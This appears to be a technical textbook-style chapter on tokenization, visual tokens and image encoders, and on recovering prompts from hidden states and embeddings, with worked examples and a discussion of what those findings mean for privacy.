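Some strange answers have causes other than strange tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post about Claude Opus 5, describes a user who sent the words "see the below" with nothing after them. The model responded as if the missing text were there. Tang and colleagues cite the post as a recent example of the token problem, but the post's explanation is that the model was completing an unfinished prompt.

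Because the same text usually has several valid splits, Tang and colleagues could repair many of the tokens without changing the model. The simplest method is to delete the merge rule that creates a bad token, but other tokens may depend on that rule. Qwen3.8's tokenizer uses the fragment "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure", so deleting the fragment's rule broke "Infrastructure", which had worked before. Deleting the rule for every bad token fixed 41% of them but raised the total number of failures. GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces only the bad ID with the equivalent sequence of tokens that the model handles best. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average.

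Part of that success has little to do with under-training, because shorter pieces make spelling and counting easier for any word. But the method also fixed 82% of the tokens that the models couldn't repeat. The models could handle those strings when they were encoded as other tokens, so the fault lay in how the models had learned the single tokens. About 5% of the failing tokens in Qwen3.8 can't be repaired this way, because no other sequence of working tokens spells the same bytes.

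## Cutting an image into vectors

A program cuts an image into squares of equal size, called patches, because an image has no words or spaces to cut at. It calculates each patch's vector from the pixel values because it has no table in which to look the patch up. OpenAI's image encoder CLIP-ViT-L/14-336 cuts images of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and its name includes both sizes.

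### From pixels to visual tokens

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resize the image | 336 × 336 pixels × 3 colours | 338,688 values |
| Cut it into patches | 336 / 14 = 24 per side | 24 × 24 = 576 patches |
| Flatten each patch into a list | 14 × 14 × 3 | 588 values per patch |
| Multiply by a learned matrix | 588 rows, 1,024 columns | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers |
| Add position | one vector per place in the grid | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers |
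| Run the image encoder | | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers |
| Merge two by two | 24 / 2 = 12 per side | 12 × 12 = 144 vectors |
| Apply the connector | | 144 visual tokens, each as long as a text embedding |
| Join with the text | 144 + number of text tokens | one sequence |

Merging is optional. Without it, the language model receives all 576 vectors.

The multiplication is easier to follow on a tiny greyscale picture with invented numbers. Let white be 1 and black 0, and take a patch of two by two pixels whose left column is black and whose right column is white. Row by row, it flattens to (0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose the learned matrix is:

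| | | |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ½ | ½ |
| ¼ | −½ | ½ |
| ¼ | ½ | −½ |
| ¼ | −½ | −½ |

The product is (0.5, −1, 0). The first number is the patch's brightness, the second compares its left and right columns, and the third compares its top and bottom rows. An all-white patch gives (1, 0, 0). But the two diagonal patterns, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), both give (0.5, 0, 0), because a matrix that turns four values into three loses some information. The matrix in the worked case turns 588 values into 1,024, so it can keep all the information.

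Two identical patches of blue sky would get identical vectors, so the model also needs to encode each patch's position. It can add a position vector to each patch's vector, or rotate queries and keys as text models do, but with separate angles for row and column. The image encoders in Gemma 4 models do both, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

The image encoder is also a transformer, usually one in which every patch can attend to all the others, including later ones. Merging then reduces the number of vectors. The model can join four neighbouring vectors end to end, which gives 4,096 numbers here, and let the connector compress them, or it can average neighbouring vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages their vectors in blocks of four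 by four, which leaves 256 visual tokens.

The connector is often a single matrix or a small MLP. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the joined sequence as

x = [p₁, …, p_m, e₁, …, e_n]

where the p's are visual tokens and the e's are text embeddings. From here on, the same layers process both.

### Vectors without strings

A patch of 588 values, each from 0 to 255, can take 256⁵⁸⁸ forms, or about 10¹⁴¹⁶, which is too many for any vocabulary to list. Most visual tokens are therefore continuous vectors with no ID or string. If you print the token IDs of a prompt that contains an image, you typically see one placeholder ID repeated 144 times, once for each visual token, with no information about the picture.

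Each token's starting position does stay readable. With 12 tokens per row, counting from 0, token 30 is in row 2 and column 6, because 30 = 2 × 12 + 6. It began as the square from pixel 168 to 195 across and 56 to 83 down. (Models that cut a large image into several tiles, or add a small overview copy, need a longer calculation.)

But a token's position is a weaker guide to its content than it seems. The MIT chapter *Transformers* points out that tokens stand directly for patches only at the input, and can become more abstract in deeper layers. After the encoder finishes, token 30 may contain information from anywhere in the picture, and other tokens may contain some of the information about its original patch. A heat map that highlights token 30 therefore marks where the token started, which may not be where its information came from.

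Merging loses more information. If a model averages 16 vectors, swapping any two leaves the average unchanged, so a dot in the top left of the block can look the same as a dot in the bottom right, unless the encoder has already added position information to the vectors. The lens methods address the separate question of whether the finished visual tokens correspond to words.

### How encoders and connectors learn

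Many encoders learn by matching images with captions. In CLIP's version, an image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item for a batch of N pairs. The score sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a learned factor. The loss for choosing the right caption is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( e^sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ e^sᵢⱼ )

and the program averages this with the loss for choosing the right image for each caption. Here is an invented batch of two:

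| | "a cat" | "a dog" | Probability of the right caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Photo of a dog | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average over the two photos is 0.41, and the loss in the other direction is 0.31. Training pulls the dog photo's vector towards "a dog" and away from "a cat". SigLIP, a Google encoder, instead treats every combination of image and text as a separate yes-or-no question. In both methods, the loss applies to one vector for the whole image. It doesn't require the vector at a given patch to describe that patch, which is another reason to be cautious about single visual tokens.

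Other encoders learn from images alone. Meta's DINOv2 trains one copy of a network to predict the output of another, slowly changing copy that receives a different crop of the same picture. The first copy also predicts the second copy's outputs for patches that are hidden from the first.

A connector usually learns from captions too. The language model receives the image and an instruction, and the loss covers only the caption's tokens y:

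L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image)

If the model gives the three tokens of a short caption probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, a three-layer MLP, and kept the encoder and the language model fixed. Training took 12,000 steps with eight captioned images each, or 96,000 examples, which is very few by the standards of language model training.

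They did this for three encoders and three language models, and a GPT-4o-based judge scored the captions from 1 to 10. CLIP and SigLIP averaged 6.8, and DINOv2, which has never seen text, averaged 4.4. Evidently an encoder can give a language model usable vectors without having learned from captions, though learning from them helps a lot. For comparison, Qwen2-VL, a finished product with much more training, scored 8.5.

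### Images as lists of codes

Some systems do give images a vocabulary, especially systems that also generate pictures. They keep a *codebook*, a table with a fixed number of learned vectors. After the encoder has produced a vector z for some part of the image, the program finds the nearest entry e and keeps only its number. Take z = (0.9, 0.2) and a codebook with four entries:

| Entry | Vector | Squared distance from z |
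|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.85 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.45 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.65 |

The code is 1. The image becomes a list of such codes, and a decoder network looks up their vectors and turns them back into pixels. In the standard recipe, training reduces

|x − x̂|² + |sg(z) − e|² + β |z − sg(e)|²

The first term compares the image x with its reconstruction x̂. The second moves the chosen entry towards z, and the third keeps z close to the entry. The mark sg tells the program to treat that quantity as fixed. (Picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so the program copies the gradient at e straight to z.)

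A code chosen from 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so a list of 256 codes takes 416 bytes. An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 bytes, so the decoder has to fill in most of the detail from what it learned about images in general.

People can't read the codes the way they read token IDs, though the two look alike. A person can collect all the patches that share code 1 and look for a common theme, but the loss only measures reconstruction, so training doesn't push an entry to match anything with a name. The decoder also uses each code together with its neighbours, so the same code can produce different pixels in two pictures. At best, most entries probably stand for something like a colour or a texture in a certain kind of surroundings.

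Ordering an image's tokens can make them easier for people to interpret. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, built a tokenizer whose earliest tokens carry broad shapes and whose later ones add detail (The Decoder, *Researchers design more compact and interpretable image tokenization method*). A decoder can therefore draw a picture from any number of them between 1 and 256. The paper's title refers to principal component analysis, which also puts the most important directions first.

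A person can decode the first ten tokens, then the first eleven, and see what the eleventh added. This makes the tokens easier to read, but they no longer have fixed positions in the image, because a token for the broad shapes of a scene doesn't belong to any one square. The decoder is also a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, and it can invent plausible detail, so a sharp picture made from one token may show things the token didn't contain.

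### Resolution and token cost

More pixels usually mean more visual tokens, and providers charge for them. Anthropic's *Vision*, a page of its documentation, charges one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. An image of 336 by 336 pixels counts as 12 × 12 = 144 tokens, the same number as in the worked case. OpenAI counts blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. In an example from its *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 patches, which the calculator multiplies by 1.2 to get 1,229 tokens. The number of tokens billed can therefore differ from the number of patches. For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists approximate budgets of 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, depending on the user's setting.

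| Image in pixels | Claude 4.7 and later | OpenAI, full size at 1.2 tokens per patch | Gemini, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 × 336 | 144 | about 145 | about 1,120 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,369 | 1,229 | about 1,120 |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | 4,784 (after shrinking) | 9,792 | about 1,120 |

At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a thousand images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels cost about $5.18.

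Providers shrink images that exceed their limits, often without telling the user. According to OpenAI's calculator, a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image on GPT-5.6 has 35,344 patches at the "original" setting. The limit is 30,000, so the system rejects it. At "high", the system shrinks the image to 2,500 patches, or about 1,600 pixels per side, so a letter 20 pixels tall ends up about 5 pixels tall.

Shrinking an image also changes coordinates. Older Claude models limit images to 1,568 pixels per side and, separately, to 1,568 tokens. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the pixel limit but would take 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the system reduces it to 924 by 1,307 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* states that Claude gives positions in the reduced image. A table corner that Claude places at (462, 653.5) is therefore at (537.5, 760) on the original scan.

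Gemma 4's resizing procedure is public. It uses patches of 16 pixels and averages them three by three, so each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels. For an image of height H and width W and a limit of N tokens, it scales both sides by

f = √(48² × N / (H × W))

and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. With a limit of 280, a photo 1,500 pixels wide and 1,000 tall has f = 0.656. The sides become 984 and 656, which round down to 960 and 624, or 20 × 13 = 260 tokens. The rounding stretches the picture slightly. Small images grow, so the image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 768 by 768 and takes 256 tokens. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) describes Gemma 4's counts as fixed at 64, 121, 256, 529 or 1,089 whatever the image's dimensions, but those are the results for square images.

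The Gemma 4 report also compares scores at limits of 280 and 1,120 tokens. MMMU Pro contains exam-style questions about images, and InfographicVQA contains questions about infographics. OmniDocBench measures errors in transcribing documents, so a lower score is better.

| Model | MMMU Pro, 280 → 1,120 | InfographicVQA, 280 → 1,120 | OmniDocBench error, 280 → 1,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.8 → 76.9 | 82.8 → 92.0 | 0.201 → 0.131 |
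| Gemma 4 12B (no image encoder) | 67.7 → 69.1 | 58.7 → 88.4 | 0.408 → 0.164 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51.4 → 52.6 | 54.8 → 70.0 | 0.307 → 0.181 |

Using four times as many tokens helps little on MMMU Pro but a great deal with small print. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) found the same pattern in a search model, where results for ordinary images levelled off at around 280 tokens while results for documents kept improving. Google recommends 560 tokens per page for PDFs in Gemini because more tokens rarely help with standard documents.

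### Text fed as an image

A page of text can enter a model as a picture of the page, which can take fewer tokens than the text itself. With the tokenizer that DeepSeek used, a text embedding is one of about 129,000 rows in a table, so it carries at most 17 bits. An image token is a continuous vector of a thousand or more numbers, which can represent several words.

Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, tested how far this goes. Their encoder cuts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them 16-fold to 256 visual tokens. Smaller images give 100 or 64. A language model then writes out the text. They used 100 English pages with 600 to 1,300 text tokens each, and these are three of the seven length groups:

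| Text tokens on the page | Precision with 100 visual tokens | Precision with 64 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 98.5% (6.7× compression) | 96.5% (10.5×) |
| 900–1,000 | 96.8% (9.7×) | 85.9% (15.1×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 87.1% (12.6×) | 59.1% (19.7×) |

The paper's summary is about 97% precision below tenfold compression and about 60% at twentyfold. The second figure rests on only four pages.

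Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, got similarly high scores on ordinary text but suspected that the language model was guessing much of it. They replaced the words with random strings of letters:

| Visual tokens | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 61.7% |

PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional program that separates seeing letters from predicting language, still read 89.5% of the random text correctly.

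Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the accuracy at high compression comes from linguistic guesswork rather than vision. A random letter in mixed case carries 5.7 bits, while a letter of English carries only one or two because the rest of the text makes it predictable. The random pages therefore hold several times as much information in the same number of tokens, and any method that exploits predictability would do worse on them. A model also could not predict 88% of an unfamiliar page without visual information about most of it.

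Their examples of single errors are more worrying. DeepSeek-OCR changed the misspelling "ayreadl" to "already" and read "Squeaker" as "Square". These errors look like correct text, which a conventional program's mistakes often don't, so a person can find them only by comparing the output with the page. This matters most for names, codes and figures, which are not predictable from context. Every mode of the model also failed between 8,000 and 10,500 text tokens, so the original results for single pages don't yet support using it for very long documents.

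### Models without an image encoder

Some models drop the image encoder and feed patches almost directly to the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits Fuyu and EVE with first showing that this works. In 2026 the design reached larger open models. Gemma 4 12B turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels (6,912 values) into a vector of 3,840 numbers with one matrix multiplication, then adds a position vector. This replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder. Google cites speed and simpler use of memory as the reasons. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, uses patches of 40 by 40 pixels and a four-layer MLP.

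The input vectors of Gemma 4 12B are easier for a person to interpret than an encoder's output because each one depends only on a single square of pixels and its position in the image. The vector isn't a perfect copy of the square, since its 3,840 numbers can't preserve every possible set of 6,912 pixel values.

The mixing still happens, but later. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026) gave Gemma 4 12B the same images after different captions and compared the image vectors layer by layer. Each image's vectors stayed nearly identical across captions up to layer 12 of 48, then diverged. The first quarter of the network apparently acts as an encoder, processing the image with little influence from the text. The model also answered questions about combined images and sound just as well when the researchers processed text, image and sound separately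 through these early layers.

Whether a separate encoder is still worth having depends on the size of the training run and the type of image. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without one at several sizes. The models without an encoder did worse at every size on text that accompanies images, but they improved faster, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model, took far more, roughly 10²⁵. However, the crossing point is extrapolated from smaller training runs, and it comes much later for screenshots, documents and captions than for science questions.

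Their measure is the loss on text, which can fall without any use of the image. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, separated the two by scoring the same text with the real image, with its 32-by-32-pixel squares shuffled, and with a plain grey image:

L(grey) − L(real) = [L(grey) − L(shuffled)] + [L(shuffled) − L(real)]

The first bracket is what the model gains from the squares in any order, such as from colours and textures. The second is what it gains from their arrangement, which includes reading. On images of documents, the second bracket was only 0.06 for a small encoder-free model after 40 billion training tokens. With a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder it was 0.70, so the correct arrangement made the right text token about twice as probable on average. On shuffled images, the two models were almost equal for five of the six image types. An untrained copy of the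 encoder didn't help over the 8 billion tokens of its run, so the early advantage comes from what the encoder has already learned, not from its design.

Large encoder-free models have mostly closed this gap. Gemma 4 12B and two others, NEO and Mono-InternVL, scored 0.53 to 0.76 on the same documents, while recent models with encoders scored 0.65 to 0.82. But Gemma 4 12B still depends heavily on resolution. When its token limit drops from 1,120 to 280, it loses 30 points on InfographicVQA, while the 31B model, which has an encoder, loses 9. At the lower limit, the 12B model also makes more errors transcribing documents than the much smaller E4B.

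## Recovering the exact text from the vectors

A person can't look up what a hidden state stands for, as they can with a text token. Still, the layers of real models seem to preserve the text, since two different prompts almost never end in the same last hidden state. This is true even though many of the layers' operations lose information. For example, ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and attention blends several vectors into one. In the toy model, "cats drink" and "dogs drink" do end in the same last hidden state.

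Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, proved this for decoder-only transformers. Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state at the last position for the prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. Then, with probability one,

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

A function is *injective* if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The function here maps prompts to vectors, not to answers, so it can be injective even though many prompts get the answer "yes". *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a commentary that borrows the paper's title, reports that thousands of people posted ChatGPT screenshots to "disprove" the result.

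The inputs must also be real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is invertible if its input has to be text, but not if its input can be any vector. Similarly, squaring gives 4 for both 2 and −2, but it gives a different result for each input if the only allowed inputs are 1, 2 and 3.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The proof follows the squared distance between the two last states as the parameters vary:

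h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

The prompts collide where h is zero, and the proof shows in three steps that a model practically never ends up there.

1. *The state depends smoothly on the parameters.* Every component that the theorem allows is *real-analytic*, which means that a power series gives its exact value near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero at just two points, whereas ReLU, which isn't analytic, is zero on half the number line. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, their embeddings already do so. If an earlier token differs, one attention head can copy it to the last position.
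2. *The starting weights are random.* Developers draw them from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, so the chance of hitting a set with no volume is zero. The number of possible prompts is finite, so this holds for all pairs at once.
3. *Training preserves the property.* A training step moves the parameters from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This can stretch and bend a region of possible parameters, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none.

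The toy model is an exception because its value matrix contains a zero set by hand to drop the third number. (It also uses ReLU, which the theorem excludes.) Changing that zero to 0.01 separates the two prompts. The third number of the last state becomes 1.4096 for "cats drink" and 1.4002 for "dogs drink", so the animal can be recovered from that state. The prediction still hardly depends on the animal, since the probability of " milk" is 87.9% after cats and 87.8% after dogs.

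Real models could have exceptions too. If two vocabulary entries had exactly the same embedding, no method could use the hidden states to tell them apart. Random starting weights make this very unlikely, but unused rows of the embedding table would be the obvious place to look for duplicates.

### How far apart the states are

The theorem guarantees that the states differ but not by how much, so a computer's rounding could still make two of them identical. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per layer. They counted two states less than 0.000001 apart as a collision, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

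In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every vocabulary entry to each in turn. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. That figure fits Gemma 3, which has 262,000 vocabulary entries and so about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2, the other model in the test, would have only about 13 billion pairs in total.

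Even these tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they check the theory more than they independently prove it. When the numbers are rounded, some different prompts must produce the same state. The last state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, which can store 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying a token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. Nearly all of those prompts are random strings of tokens, so two prompts that anyone would write may never share a state.

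The most detailed follow-up, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), points out that the guarantee about training applies to exact arithmetic and doesn't cover common practices such as low-precision updates or clipping large gradients. Hidden-state vectors also get longer with depth, so comparing distances across layers requires correcting for length. After this correction, the distances stayed roughly the same from layer to layer. Changing one token moved the last state less in long prompts than in short ones.

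Rounding the hidden states can erase small differences between them. In the altered toy model, 1.4096 and 1.4002 stay distinct when rounded to two decimal places, but both become 1.4 when rounded to one. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to 8 bits per number, no prompts collided, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the model's weights to 4 bits instead and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes how the model computes the states, which can still differ by small amounts.

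### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt. It needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer. It relies on each state depending only on its own token and the tokens before it.

Suppose someone has the toy model's weights and its three hidden states for "cats drink", but not the text. To keep the search short, let the vocabulary contain only "cat", "s" and " drink". At each position, SipIt adds one candidate at a time to the text recovered so far, runs the model and checks whether the resulting hidden state matches the known one.

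| Position | Observed state | With "cat" | With "s" | With " drink" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 1) | **(4, 0, 1)** | (2, −2, 0) | (−2, 2, 2) |
| 2 | (2.5, −1.5, 0) | (4, 0, 1) | **(2.5, −1.5, 0)** | (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | (−0.34, 1.40, 1.40) | (3.98, −0.02, 1) | (2.33, −1.67, 0) | **(−0.34, 1.40, 1.40)** |

The first match is "cat", so the candidates at position 2 are "cat" followed by each token. The second match is "s" and the third is " drink". With the full vocabulary, this method would also distinguish cats from dogs in the original toy model, because their states differ at the first position.

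The search takes at most nine trials, even though there are 27 possible three-token prompts. In general, a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V entries takes at most T × V trials instead of Vᵀ. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, that is about a million trials instead of about 10⁹⁴.

SipIt still finds the right token when the observed states contain some error, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. At position 3, the closest candidates are "cat" and "s", which are 2.53 apart, so any error below 1.26 leaves the result unchanged.

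A million trials would still be slow, so SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them made up of random tokens. It recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took about 3,890 seconds. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their weights rounded to 4 bits, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

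Other researchers have since confirmed that the method works. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token web texts with GPT-2 Small. It recovered all of them, taking 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method searches among continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly at its standard setting, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidates.

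That method failed mostly on common tokens such as "the", " and" and the comma, whose embeddings are close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so the errors do little to protect the most sensitive parts of a text. Someone using the method can also detect a failure without seeing the original text, because the computed states stop matching the observed ones after a wrong token. The accumulated error is then about ten billion times as large as for a correct recovery.

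Models much larger than GPT-2 Small are vulnerable too. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all the text of prompts, including questions from patients to doctors, from the intermediate states of Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters. They studied *split inference*, in which a user's device runs the first layers and sends the resulting states to a server. Some people had hoped this would keep the text private.

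### When only the last state is available

According to the theorem, the last state alone identifies the prompt, but the paper gives no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state. Without the earlier states, SipIt can't confirm the first token before moving to the second.

The search is much harder without the model's hidden states. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover random tokens using only a model's weights and output scores. With the smallest GPT-2, they recovered 99.9% of one-token inputs and 93.7% of five-token inputs, but only 0.2% of ten-token inputs. On a small model trained on children's stories, they recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens.

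Another approach is to train a second model to guess the text, which usually recovers the meaning better than the exact words. For example, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs the meaning of a prompt from a single final hidden state.

### Sentence embeddings

A *sentence embedding* is one vector that represents a whole text. Companies store many of these vectors in databases to search documents by meaning, sometimes assuming that nobody can turn the vectors back into text.

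Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. Their method, Vec2Text, uses one trained model to guess the text from its vector. The program then embeds the guess, compares the new vector with the original, and uses a second trained model to revise the guess. It repeats the embedding, comparison and revision for up to 50 rounds. The method needs access to the embedding model but not to its weights.

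Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from the vectors of GTR-base, an open model. From the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of texts about that long and only 8% of texts about 81 tokens long. Partial recovery can still identify a person. In excerpts from clinical notes with invented patient names, the method recovered 26% of excerpts exactly but 89% of the full names.

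*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests the method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
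| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

GTR-base scores far below the 92% of the earlier study, but the two tests differed. Elaasar and Lopes used a different kind of text, at most five rounds of correction, and a simpler search that keeps only one guess at a time. In the earlier study, the simpler search alone reduced the rate from 92% to 40.6%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the text can't be recovered. The high score for health-related instructions may come partly from repeated phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", so it may not apply to medical records.

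Later methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one that works with a few leaked embeddings and another that needs no training. However, every method it surveys requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

Adding random noise to the vectors protects the text less than it first seemed to. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of noise reduced the quality score of the recovered text to 13% of its original value while barely affecting search. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) found that an attacker whose method accounts for the noise can still recover considerable text. However, when *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) combined noise with merging every four tokens into one vector, the attack it tested recovered no meaningful wording, though a stronger attack might.

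### Next-token probabilities

A model's output probabilities also contain information about the prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word early in a text with a synonym. The most likely next tokens hardly changed, but the probabilities of unlikely ones changed slightly. A model trained to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities for a single next token recovered 27% of prompts to Llama 2 7B exactly.

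These traces survive because the probabilities hold almost everything in the last hidden state h. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for tokens i and j, then

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

In the toy model, the rows for " milk" and " water" differ by (0, 0, 2). The tokens' probabilities are 87.9% and 5.3%, whose natural logarithms differ by 2.81. Dividing this by 2 gives 1.40, the third number of the hidden state. With enough such pairs, one can solve for the whole vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) therefore extends the injectivity proof to output probabilities, with the same caveats about rounding.

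Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used this relation to compress the probabilities, so they could feed several generation steps to their trained model. For Llama 2 Chat, this method recovered 24% of prompts exactly from one step and 51% from 64 steps. For Llama 3 Instruct, the best rate was 33%. The 24% figure is also a rough measure of what such a model can recover from a single final hidden state, since the compressed probabilities hold nearly the same information.

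Recovering a prompt from the answer's text alone is less certain, because many prompts can lead to similar answers. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PTP* that the recovered prompt may differ from the original and still produce much the same response.

### Stored vectors are user text

Anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should protect them like the text they came from. If a company deletes a conversation but keeps the hidden states for every position, anyone with those states and the model's weights can recover the conversation. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer states as no less sensitive than the original text, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection duties should apply. Nikolaou and colleagues also note that Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model's parameters are not personal data, but that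 this argument concerned training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

Sentence embeddings deserve similar care, even though recovering the text from them is less reliable, because future methods may be able to recover it from vectors stored today.

### What the recovered text leaves out

SipIt recovers a prompt by running the model on candidate texts and checking whether their hidden states match the ones it was given. It doesn't interpret those states, so it returns the same text from an early layer as from a late one. Recovering the prompt therefore doesn't show what the model has worked out from it, and someone who already has the prompt learns nothing new.

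The theorem also applies before training, when a model with random weights has learned nothing about language but still gives different prompts different states. When von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the gaps between states, corrected for length, stayed within a narrow range throughout. How well a model separates prompts is therefore weak evidence of what it has learned.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information in the hidden states, the information is still there. This is correct if the hidden states are computed without rounding, but it is a weak claim because it applies to anything that can be computed from the prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, using its usual digit grouping, got most of Zheng and colleagues' ten-digit arithmetic problems wrong, even though its hidden states determined the questions and therefore the right answers.

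## Why the numbers inside the model cannot be read one by one

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Together they almost certainly determine the prompt, but nobody can label them one by one, with one number standing for past tense and the next for cats. The toy model is misleading here because its hand-written numbers are much easier to label than trained ones.

### The same model in other coordinates

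Suppose a model stores two properties of a word in two numbers. The first is 1 if the word names an animal, and the second is 1 if the word is plural. Rotating every vector by 45 degrees turns (x, y) into (0.71x − 0.71y, 0.71x + 0.71y).

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| "cats" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| "spoons" | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The dot product of "cat" and "cats" is 1 before the rotation. Afterwards it is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41, which is also 1. The other dot products and the lengths of the vectors don't change either. But the individual numbers no longer have obvious meanings. The first now holds the difference between the two properties, so it is 0 for "cats", which is both an animal and a plural. The second holds their sum.

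A model can work with the rotated vectors just as well if its weights rotate too. Suppose that one part of the model detects plurals by taking the dot product with (0, 1), which gives 1 for "cats". After the rotation, the weights of that detector become (−0.71, 0.71), and their dot product with (0, 1.41) is again 1. The same trick works for every matrix W that reads from the residual stream. If R is the rotation and Rᵀ undoes it, then

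(hR)(RᵀW) = hW

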